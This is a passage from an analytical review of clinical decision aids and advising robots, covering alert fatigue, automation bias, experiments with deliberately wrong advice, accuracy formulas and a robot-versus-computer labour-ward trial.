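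Some of the remaining gap may come from good advice that physicians rejected or overlooked, and some from their reluctance to write out every condition and fallback for a hypothetical patient. Staff of the company behind the system co-wrote the study, and the score measures what a plan contains, not what would happen to the patient. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a clinician with a good tool will perform at least as well as the tool.

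### What caregivers say they gain

Caregivers often describe the benefit as confidence, or as a check on their own impressions. Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in long-term care*, interviewed 24 Dutch care professionals, 13 of them nurses. One nurse said her team still relied on "gut feeling" when it was unsure what was happening in a client's home, and that data could show what was really going on. Others expected a decision aid to help inexperienced staff and temporary workers who don't know a client's habits. Another nurse thought shared information would make colleagues feel less alone with difficult decisions, such as reducing someone's care. These are expectations, because the interviewers asked about two imaginary systems. Sixteen of the 24 also had a formal role in promoting digital technology, which may have made them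 more hopeful than their colleagues.

Nurses who already use such tools report similar gains. Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in six Egyptian hospitals and interviewed 14. Thirteen of the 14 said the tools supported their decisions, for example when an alert confirmed their assessment or reminded them of something they might have missed. One said, "It helps, not decides…I still rely on my experience." Some of their examples involved barcode scanners and infusion pumps with fixed safety limits, which are not AI.

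Neither study measured whether the nurses made better decisions. The Egyptian survey's decision-making questionnaire measured whether nurses tend towards intuition or analysis, not whether their decisions were right. Training or support with AI tools had no statistically significant link with how much necessary care nurses reported missing.

Greater confidence is welcome if decisions improve with it, but researchers have to measure the two separately, as the Kenyan clinics show. In a parallel study cited by Agweyu and colleagues, clinical officers felt that AI Consult improved their diagnostic reasoning and made them more thorough. The review of their records partly supports this, but the trial could not show that fewer of their treatments failed.

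### What this evidence implies for robots

None of the advising robots described earlier has a measured benefit to patients. The Maribor paper only describes a plan, Gombolay and colleagues compared their robot with a computer in a simulation, and the Japanese survey does not show whether the change in night rounds made residents safer.

Some of the evidence from software should carry over to robots. A score from a program like CONCERN is as accurate when a robot reads it out as when it appears on a screen. A robot that alerts someone with no power to act is likely to achieve as little as Bailey's alerts did.

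The trials cannot show how the overall effect of advice changes when a robot delivers it, which would require trials with robots. The whole team could see CONCERN's icon at once and look at it when they had time, whereas a robot talks to whoever is nearby and may interrupt them. Patients in Kenya never saw AI Consult's screen. If a robot gave its advice aloud at the bedside, the patient would hear it, and the caregiver might then find it harder to disagree. A robot might also do better than a screen, for instance by taking a missing measurement before it gives advice.

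### How good advice goes unused

Caregivers ignore advice partly because so much of it has been wrong. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial on nursing, describes a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient who seems stable on examination. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex, which is known as alert fatigue. The size of the problem is uncertain. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) reports that 72% to 99% of patient-monitoring alarms are false, but this range comes from other studies with different equipment. The trade publication Citeline quotes an estimate of around 200 alerts per patient per day from conventional monitoring, in an article about an AI system meant to replace it.

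The worked example in the previous section shows why ignoring alerts can seem reasonable. Of 114 alerts, 98 were false, so a nurse who dismissed them all would be right 86% of the time. She would also miss all 16 patients the alerts could have helped her find. By that section's rule, checking is worthwhile if missing a deterioration is more than about six times as bad as a needless check, and most nurses would probably consider it much worse than that. But if each check takes ten minutes, 114 checks take 19 hours, so a nurse on a short-staffed ward may ignore even alerts she believes because she has no time to check them.

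In the Kenyan trial, the advice from AI Consult was usually sound. Physicians on an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. An earlier version, which *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes, gave advice only if the officer pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. The trial version gave it automatically, so officers could no longer miss it by failing to ask.

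The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response clinically unjustified in 716 cases. Officers had rejected the advice in only 232, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it. Counting rejected alerts can therefore miss under-reliance, for example if an officer changes the drug as advised but leaves out the recommended test.

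These figures suggest that much good advice went unused, but they don't show how many patients were harmed as a result. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. The panel also judged the records, which may have left out an officer's reason for not following the advice, such as a patient being unable to afford the test. For the same reasons, a high rate of rejected alerts does not prove under-reliance, and hospitals need to know how often the rejected advice was right.

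### Whether clinicians have a duty to use reliable tools

If ignoring good advice can harm patients, clinicians may have a duty to use a tool that reliably gives it. Clinicians owe their patients reasonable care, which includes taking easy steps to avoid mistakes. A doctor who judged fevers by touch and refused to use a thermometer would be failing her patients, even if she usually guessed correctly. If a decision aid is better than unaided judgement at some task and takes only a moment to consult, refusing to use it seems just as hard to defend, because the patient bears the risk even if the clinician may feel more independent without it.

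This argument better supports a duty to consult the tool than a duty to obey it. Suppose that in 100 cases a tool is right in 90 and a clinician working alone is right in 80. Both are right in 75 cases, only the tool in 15, only the clinician in 5 and neither in 5. If she always follows the tool, she is right in 90 cases. If she can tell which is right whenever they disagree, she is right in 95. But if she keeps her own view in all 5 cases where only she is right, and also in 8 of the 15 where only the tool is right, she is right in 87. Letting her override the tool helps patients only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones.

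In some studies, the software alone outperformed clinicians who were using it, which suggests that clinicians often fail this test, at least on written cases. In those cases, though, the software has all the information the clinician has. On a real ward, she can also see the patient, talk to the family and know which room has the cardiac monitor, so there will be more cases in which she is right and the software is wrong. Always following the advice would also let the software's mistakes through. In Kenya, the panel rated the advice as somewhat or clearly unsafe in 42 of the 1,000 red-alert cases. Randomised experiments have shown that clinicians already accept some wrong advice, even without a duty to follow it.

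A duty to consult also depends on evidence that the tool works for the patients in question. The CONCERN trial gives hospitals like those in the study a strong reason to try the score and check its results locally. Once a hospital has done so, a nurse or doctor has little excuse for not glancing at the icon. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, so it gives no such reason to use the score for them. The case for AI Consult is weaker because its trial did not establish a benefit to patients. Its low cost and the better records make it reasonable to use, but an officer who preferred to work without it would not clearly be wronging anyone.

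Employers would also have duties. A nurse cannot be at fault for failing to make 19 hours of checks in a 12-hour shift, so whoever sets the alert threshold must also provide enough staff to respond. How employers enforce a duty matters too. Limongi argues that systems that require a written justification for every disagreement penalise clinical judgement, because agreeing with the machine becomes easier. One of the Dutch nurses whom Lukkien and colleagues interviewed similarly worried that professionals might no longer be free to reject a recommendation or judge the situation for themselves.

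Caregivers may disagree with a decision aid for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Another nurse in the Dutch study imagined an autistic man who often withdraws to his room and feels better for it. A decision aid might correctly record that he rarely comes out and warn that he is at risk of loneliness. A caregiver who knows him would leave him alone, because company would overstimulate him. By consulting the tool and considering its warning, she would have done all that a duty to consult such tools can reasonably require.

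## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Every decision aid sometimes gives bad advice, and trained nurses and doctors often accept it. Researchers attribute much of this to automation bias, in which people rely on automated advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. Even a careful nurse who doesn't trust machines blindly can reach a wrong decision this way, through several steps that each seem reasonable. The same steps save her time when the advice is right.

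### How wrong advice takes hold

Suppose a nurse finds an 82-year-old patient drowsy and confused two days after a hip operation. A decision aid suggests a urinary infection and recommends asking the doctor about antibiotics. The actual cause is too much morphine, which slow breathing would reveal.

The nurse sees the suggestion while she is still forming her own view, so she looks at the patient with an infection in mind. The urine is cloudy, which seems to fit, although older people often have cloudy urine without an infection. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that early information biases later judgements towards it, even when that information is wrong.

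Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an estimate from a working AI program beside each image. A common measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

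An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as their own first estimate, and its influence grew when they were short of time.

Adjusting an estimate towards a second opinion is often sensible, and the experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but they also moved towards its mistakes. For example, one method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, an expert who first estimated 22% and then gave equal weight to an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 31%. The laboratory might then test an unsuitable sample and report no mutation when there is one.

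In about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert changed an estimate from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Some of these experts might have changed their answers without advice, because estimates made by eye vary from one occasion to the next. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

To check the suggestion of an infection, the nurse would have to count the patient's breaths for a minute, look at the pupils and add up the morphine doses on the chart while other patients wait. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have.

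The effort needed to check advice depends on the kind of advice. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

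The nurse will probably also check a suggestion less carefully if the tool's last 20 were right. But a tool that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting 20 suggestions in a row right. Those 20 suggestions may also have been for patients with infections, which would make them weak evidence that the tool is right about a patient on morphine.

Finally, the nurse may not look for a contrary sign, or may find one and give it too little weight. She may never count the patient's breaths because an infection already seems to explain the confusion, or she may count nine a minute and attribute the slow rate to sleep.

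Advice from people can mislead in the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy about as much under either label. But a software mistake can spread further than a colleague's, because every ward that uses the program may receive the same wrong suggestion.

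### Commission and omission errors

A medication program might recommend a patient's usual evening insulin when nobody has recorded that he has stopped eating. A nurse who follows the recommendation makes a commission error, and the patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low.

An omission error can start when a patient's early warning score is low because the latest recorded breathing rate is from that morning. The patient is now breathing fast, but the nurse sees no alert and walks past. She makes this error without being told to do anything wrong, because she takes the lack of an alert as evidence that the patient is well.

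Omission errors are harder to trace. After a commission error, investigators can compare the recommendation with what the nurse did, but an omission error leaves no alert to review, and the nurse may not remember deciding anything. A nursing home that replaces fixed night rounds with sensor alarms is particularly exposed to omission errors, because a resident whose sensor fails may get no visit.

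Some evidence on omission errors comes from an eye-tracking study of breast screening, summarised by Sánchez, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They also looked at the relevant images less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that they partly stopped searching, rather than seeing the cancers and dismissing them. The study was small and, by design, included more AI errors than readers would normally meet.

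### What happened when researchers planted errors

In the most recent experiment, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online survey company. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

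Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per vignette, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers from this group as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

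The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They made the right choice in 942 of 1,428 decisions (66%), whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time. Their average trust rating was about 0.8 points lower for wrong advice, after adjustment for other factors. But these results do not show that individual nurses doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway, because the same averages could arise if some participants saw the error and rejected the advice while others noticed nothing.

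The experiment gives little evidence that a few correct recommendations are enough to make people complacent. The first four recommendations were right. When the fifth was wrong, average trust dropped from 5.38 to 3.56 in one of the two sets of vignettes. Across both sets, 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted this first wrong recommendation, compared with 50% for wrong advice overall. However, everyone saw this error fifth, and it may simply have been easier to spot than later ones.

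These vignettes required some diagnoses and treatment decisions that nurses do not usually make. The labour-ward nurses described earlier, who rejected 88% of bad assignments, were judging familiar decisions. Choudhury and colleagues also relied on participants to report whether they were nurses or physicians.

Physicians were also vulnerable when making diagnoses, a task they were trained to do. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the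 six cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice had no errors, the flawed-advice group was right in only about 62% of the three with errors.

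Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be help that the flawed-advice group missed rather than harm it suffered. Sánchez adds that the trial cannot show whether training reduces the problem, because every participant had been trained.

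An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

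| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced radiologists categorized fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The fake product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and the radiologists' mistakes could not harm patients.

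A real program's mistakes can also mislead clinicians. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Their AI model had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Its feedback generally improved the radiographers' accuracy, but not when the model was wrong. The feedback also did not help the students on images that showed an injury or disease.

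Published error rates differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants accepted 50% of wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts abandoned an initially correct judgement after wrong advice in 7% of all assisted judgements, and they cite earlier studies in which this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, accepted wrong recommendations made up 26% of all decisions, but the researchers did not record how many of those participants would have been right without the advice.

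### Why dermatologists mostly kept their own answers

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

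When dermatologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The advice corrected 139 answers and led dermatologists to abandon 82 right ones. That net gain of 57 right answers in 5,352 decisions accounts for the improvement of one percentage point.

These dermatologists resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted advice in general. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and a wrong answer in 10%. The paper reports that reliance was stronger for right advice than for wrong advice, but the difference was very small. In 1,245 cases, the dermatologists' caution led them to keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one.

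Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the contrast with the nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' study. The dermatologists committed to one of two labels before they saw the advice. The nurses saw a diagnosis and a recommendation together with the case, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

Expertise probably mattered too. Dermatologists judge skin lesions every day, while most of the nurses were judging diagnoses outside their usual role. The more experienced dermatologists also relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, depended less on the software.

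The dermatologists could also check the advice more easily, by looking at the lesion again and comparing it with the many they had seen. A nurse reading a vignette could not examine the patient or order a test, so unless she already knew the condition, she could judge little more than whether the recommendation sounded plausible.

Expertise and access to the image do not always protect clinicians from wrong advice. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had both and still followed many wrong suggestions. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a suggestion may more easily tip a close decision between neighbouring grades. The radiologists had also seen ten correct suggestions in a row. None of these experiments varied task, expertise and ease of checking separately, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributes.

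### How accurate a tool must be to help

Clinicians may follow some wrong advice and still make better decisions overall. Whether they do depends on four quantities:

- *a*: how often the clinician is right without help
- *p*: how often the tool is right
- *c*: how often she accepts right advice
- *w*: how often she accepts wrong advice

Suppose that after rejecting advice she is right with her usual probability, *a*. The accuracy of the clinician and tool together is then:

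joint accuracy = *p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*a*

The first main term covers cases in which the tool is right, and the second covers cases in which it is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a clinician is right 80% of the time and her tool is right 90% of the time. She accepts 95% of right advice and, like Choudhury and colleagues' participants, 50% of wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the tool is right in 900. She accepts its advice in 855 of these and rejects it in 45, but still reaches the right answer in 36 of the 45, so she makes 891 right decisions in these 900 cases.

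The tool is wrong in the other 100 cases. She accepts the advice in 50 and is wrong in all of them. She rejects it in the remaining 50 and is right in 40. In total, she makes 931 right decisions, compared with 800 without the tool, so her accuracy rises from 80% to 93%.

In the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, however, she would have been right in 80 without it and is now right in only 40. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see a clear success and miss that patients in those 100 cases were half as likely to receive the right decision.

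The same figures show when the tool stops helping. Each right recommendation raises her chance of being right by *c*(1 − *a*), or 0.19. Each wrong one lowers it by *wa*, or 0.40. A wrong recommendation therefore does about twice as much damage as a right one does good. The two effects balance when:

*p* = *wa* / [*c*(1 − *a*) + *wa*] = 0.40 / 0.59 ≈ 0.68

If the tool is right less than about 68% of the time, the clinician in this example does better without it. This threshold rises with the clinician's own accuracy. With the same acceptance rates, it is about 83% for someone who is right 90% of the time without the tool and 44% for someone who is right 60% of the time. A tool that helps a newcomer could therefore make an expert less accurate.

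The calculation assumes that the clinician's own accuracy is the same whether the tool is right or wrong, and whether she accepts or rejects its advice. However, a faint shadow on a scan may lead both the clinician and the software to the wrong answer. Anchoring could also affect her thinking after she has rejected a suggestion. But she may reject wrong advice mainly when she knows the right answer, which would make her rejections more accurate than the formula assumes. The table shows an example of each, with the other figures unchanged.

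| Assumption | Joint accuracy | Accuracy where the tool is wrong, without and with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independence holds | 93.1% | 80% and 40% |
| The clinician alone is right in only half of the cases where the tool is wrong, but still in 80% overall | 91.8% | 50% and 25% |
| Anchoring lowers her accuracy after a rejection to 60% | 91.2% | 80% and 30% |
| She rejects wrong advice only when she knows the right answer | 94.1% | 80% and 50% |

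The clinician's ability to correct the tool's mistakes changes a great deal, even though the average hardly changes. If she finds the same cases hard as the tool does, her review offers less protection than her overall accuracy would lead one to expect. The formula also assumes that several possible answers remain after she rejects a recommendation, whereas in a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

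Clinicians may also accept wrong advice more often from a tool with a better record. Suppose a new version is right 95% of the time, and clinicians become so used to its success that they accept 90% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the tool's mistakes fall from 100 to 50, but the number clinicians accept falls only from 50 to 45. Joint accuracy rises to about 94%, but when the new version is wrong, the clinician is right just 8% of the time.

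### From vignettes to daily practice

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Because researchers control the advice and know the right answer, such studies can show that wrong advice changes decisions, but not how often this happens in the care of real patients.

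Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in practice. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the recommendations were wrong, whereas reviewers in the Kenyan trial rated about 4% of the red-alert advice as unsafe. Frequent errors, with feedback after each one, may have made participants more suspicious than a nurse who sees one error a month, so the experiments could underestimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice. But people may also take less care in an online test than with a patient who could be harmed, which would lead the experiments to overestimate it.

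Researchers who plant errors also decide how obvious they are. An impossible room assignment is easier to reject than a plausible diagnosis with one missing detail. A real program may make most of its mistakes on particular kinds of patient, such as those with few measurements or unlike the people in its training data. The share of planted errors that participants accept is therefore a poor estimate of *w* for any particular product.

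A vignette also leaves out ways a clinician could discover a mistake. On a real ward, the nurse with the confused patient could return after half an hour, hear from his daughter that he was alert before his last dose of morphine, or ask a colleague to look at him, though on a busy shift she may have no time for any of these checks. Real decisions are also often less clear-cut than accepting or rejecting advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting.

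Evidence from real patient care is older and more limited than evidence from vignettes. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, half the rate in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, which involved a different task and a newer kind of software. But in 10% of cases, the mistake led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

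## Whether advice from a robot is trusted more than advice from a screen

In the experiments described so far, clinicians saw wrong advice as text or marks on a screen. A robot could give the same advice aloud at the bedside while facing the nurse and pointing at the patient. If people rely more on advice delivered this way, using a robot would increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. The evidence is thin, because only one experiment seems to have given clinicians good and bad advice from both a robot and a computer.

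### Why a body might raise reliance

Researchers use the word embodiment for a robot's physical presence in the user's surroundings. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), embodiment adds movement, gaze, posture, gestures and a position in the room to a conversational program.

A robot's physical presence may make its advice harder to ignore. A nurse can close a pop-up without thinking, but a robot that stands beside her until she answers may feel more like a colleague. It can also use gaze and gesture to direct her attention to a particular patient or drip. Spoken advice reaches her when her hands are busy, but a computer can speak too, so a fair comparison must give both the same voice.

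A robot may also seem better informed than it is. If it has just rolled out of a patient's room with cameras on its head, a nurse may assume it has seen how the patient looks. But its advice might be based on the same record as an alert on her screen, including the same breathing rate from that morning.

A physical body could also make caregivers rely less on a robot's advice. If they see the robot bump into a bed, they may trust its sepsis risk score less, although its steering and the score are unrelated.

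If a robot only makes nurses notice advice they would have missed, it helps with the ignored alerts described earlier. But if it makes advice more believable whether or not the advice is right, nurses will also accept more of its mistakes.

### Early experiments and the mock fire

Early laboratory studies, several of which Gombolay and colleagues summarise, mostly favoured the robot. In 2011, Bainbridge and colleagues found that people moving books were more willing to carry out unusual requests from a robot in the room than from the same robot on video. Leyzberg and colleagues found in 2014 that people solving Sudoku-like puzzles followed more strategy advice from a physical robot. In a 2008 study by Kiesler and colleagues, people ate fewer calories after health advice from a robot in the room than after advice from a video or an animated character. *The benefit of being physically present*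 (Li, 2015) surveys experiments of this kind.

Most of these participants were novices and the robots mostly gave good advice, so the studies can show that people comply more with a robot, but not that they comply when they shouldn't. A human-like appearance may also affect trust, separately from having a body. In a 2012 study by Pak and colleagues, younger adults answering questions about diabetes trusted a decision aid more when it had human-like features, while older adults were indifferent to them.

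*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known case of people following a faulty robot, which took place in a mock fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

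Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the door they had entered through. Robinette told R&D World that 37 people followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

Retellings often overstate the result. Georgia Tech quotes Robinette as saying that all the volunteers followed the robot, and Gombolay and colleagues repeat this. He may have meant only part of the experiment, because Georgia Tech adds that people questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the fire. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

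People followed a robot they had just seen fail. However, no group received the same directions from a screen or loudspeaker, so the experiment cannot show that the robot's body was the reason. The volunteers also could not see where the fire was, and they may have assumed that an emergency robot could. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure.

*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the result as a design risk and as one reason to build robots that stay out of evacuees' way instead of leading them. But people do not always follow robots. Georgia Tech notes that in computer simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which the robot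 persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Wagner, who also worked on the mock fire, warns against assuming that laboratory results predict behaviour in a real emergency, when people are tense and may not consider how well the robot has performed.

### The labour-ward experiment

Gombolay and colleagues tested whether experts are as easily led by a robot. Their 2018 experiment extends the 17-person version mentioned at the start to 24 nurses and physicians. After an eight-minute tutorial, each participant played the labour-ward simulation four times as the resource nurse. Each game lasted ten minutes and covered four simulated hours. The scheduler described earlier generated the advice.

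In two games, the advice came from Nao, a small humanoid robot that stayed in one place and gestured as it spoke. In the other two, it came from a computer. In both cases, players heard the same synthetic male voice and saw the same text on the screen. They could not accept or reject the advice until the voice had finished.

Participants got good advice in two consecutive games and bad advice in the other two, and did not know which they were getting. Some started with good advice and others with bad. The robot and the computer each gave every participant good advice in one game and bad advice in another.

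This is a careful test of the effect of a robot's body, because almost everything else stayed the same. But it compared the robot only with a computer that spoke, so a hospital cannot tell from the result how a robot would compare with a silent icon such as CONCERN's.

The paper's text and one of its tables attach the terms "Type I" and "Type II" to opposite errors. The raw counts avoid the confusion:

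| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice accepted | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Good advice rejected | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.34 for bad advice and 0.24 for good). Participants made 46 errors in 412 decisions with the robot and 48 in 417 with the computer, about 11% in both cases.

Participants accepted slightly more good advice and slightly more bad advice from the robot. This could be because a physical body made them rely on advice a little more without improving their judgement, but it could also be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accepting bad advice, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about 3 percentage points lower with the robot to 9 points higher. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect in this setting, but not a moderate one.

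The researchers also tested whether the robot and the computer were statistically equivalent, which is a stronger claim than finding no difference. They report equivalence for only one of the two error rates. Going by the labels in that passage, this is the rate of rejecting good advice, so they did not establish equivalence for the rate of accepting bad advice.

Some of the bad advice was impossible to follow, as in the earlier test of the scheduler. Hardly anyone accepts an impossible assignment from any source, which makes a difference between robot and computer harder to detect.

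Whether a small general rise in acceptance would harm patients depends on the decision aid. In the formula from the previous section, *a* is how often the clinician is right alone and *p* is how often the tool is right. If a robot raises the acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount *d*, joint accuracy changes by:

*d*[*p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*a*] = *d*(*p* − *a*)

The extra reliance therefore helps on average exactly when the tool is right more often than the clinician. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the robot makes her accept both correct and incorrect advice 10 percentage points more often. Joint accuracy then rises by one point if the tool is right 90% of the time and falls by one point if it is right 70% of the time. Even with the better tool, she does worse in the cases where it is wrong. The robot would lower her accuracy in those cases from the 40% in the earlier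 example to 32%.

Participants found the robot more likeable than the computer. They rated the robot significantly better on seven of 37 questions and the computer significantly better on none, though about two of the 37 would reach significance by chance alone. The clearest difference was in how interesting each would be to use, and others concerned friendliness and sociability. Trust hardly differed, at 4.22 out of 7 for the robot and 4.16 for the computer. The quality of the advice made a much larger difference to trust, which was 5.17 for good advice and 3.22 for bad advice.

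Ratings of whether the adviser was deceptive, suspicious or a source of security also changed less with the quality of the advice when the adviser was the robot. Gombolay and colleagues welcome this as tolerance of errors, since every robot will sometimes be wrong. But it could equally be a warning sign, because calibrated trust should fall when advice gets worse, and that is less likely if people still think well of the adviser after a run of bad advice.

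### When the quality of the advice changed

Gombolay and colleagues also conclude that the robot improved performance when good advice turned bad or bad advice turned good. This would be valuable because a hospital's software may get worse without warning after an update or a change in its patients. Their evidence is a comparison of the second game with the third, when the quality of the advice switched.

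| Game | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad advice accepted** | | |
| 1 | 9 of 51 (17.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
| 2 | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| 3, just after good advice | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 9 of 51 (17.6%) |
| 4 | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 3 of 55 (5.5%) |
| **Good advice rejected** | | |
| 1 | 8 of 54 (14.8%) | 7 of 43 (16.3%) |
| 2 | 2 of 51 (3.9%) | 7 of 57 (12.3%) |
| 3, just after bad advice | 7 of 56 (12.5%) | 9 of 50 (18.0%) |
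| 4 | 3 of 47 (6.4%) | 4 of 53 (7.5%) |

In the second game, participants accepted 6.7% of the computer's bad advice. In the third game, participants who had just received good advice accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad advice. The paper reports this increase as significant (p = 0.036), but not the corresponding increase for the robot.

The value of 0.036 fits a one-sided test, which counts only increases as evidence. The overall comparisons between robot and computer were two-sided, and a two-sided test of this increase gives 0.073, above the paper's threshold of 0.05. For the robot, the paper reports 0.461, close to the two-sided result from the raw counts (0.47). The paper may therefore have used a one-sided test for the computer and a two-sided test for the robot.

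The rise was 11.0 percentage points for the computer and 4.7 for the robot, a difference well within chance (p about 0.48). Even if the rise were significant for only one system, that would not prove that the systems differ. Counting all errors in the third game, when the quality had just changed, gives a more direct comparison. Participants made 14 errors in 105 decisions with the robot and 18 in 101 with the computer, which is also compatible with no difference (p about 0.37).

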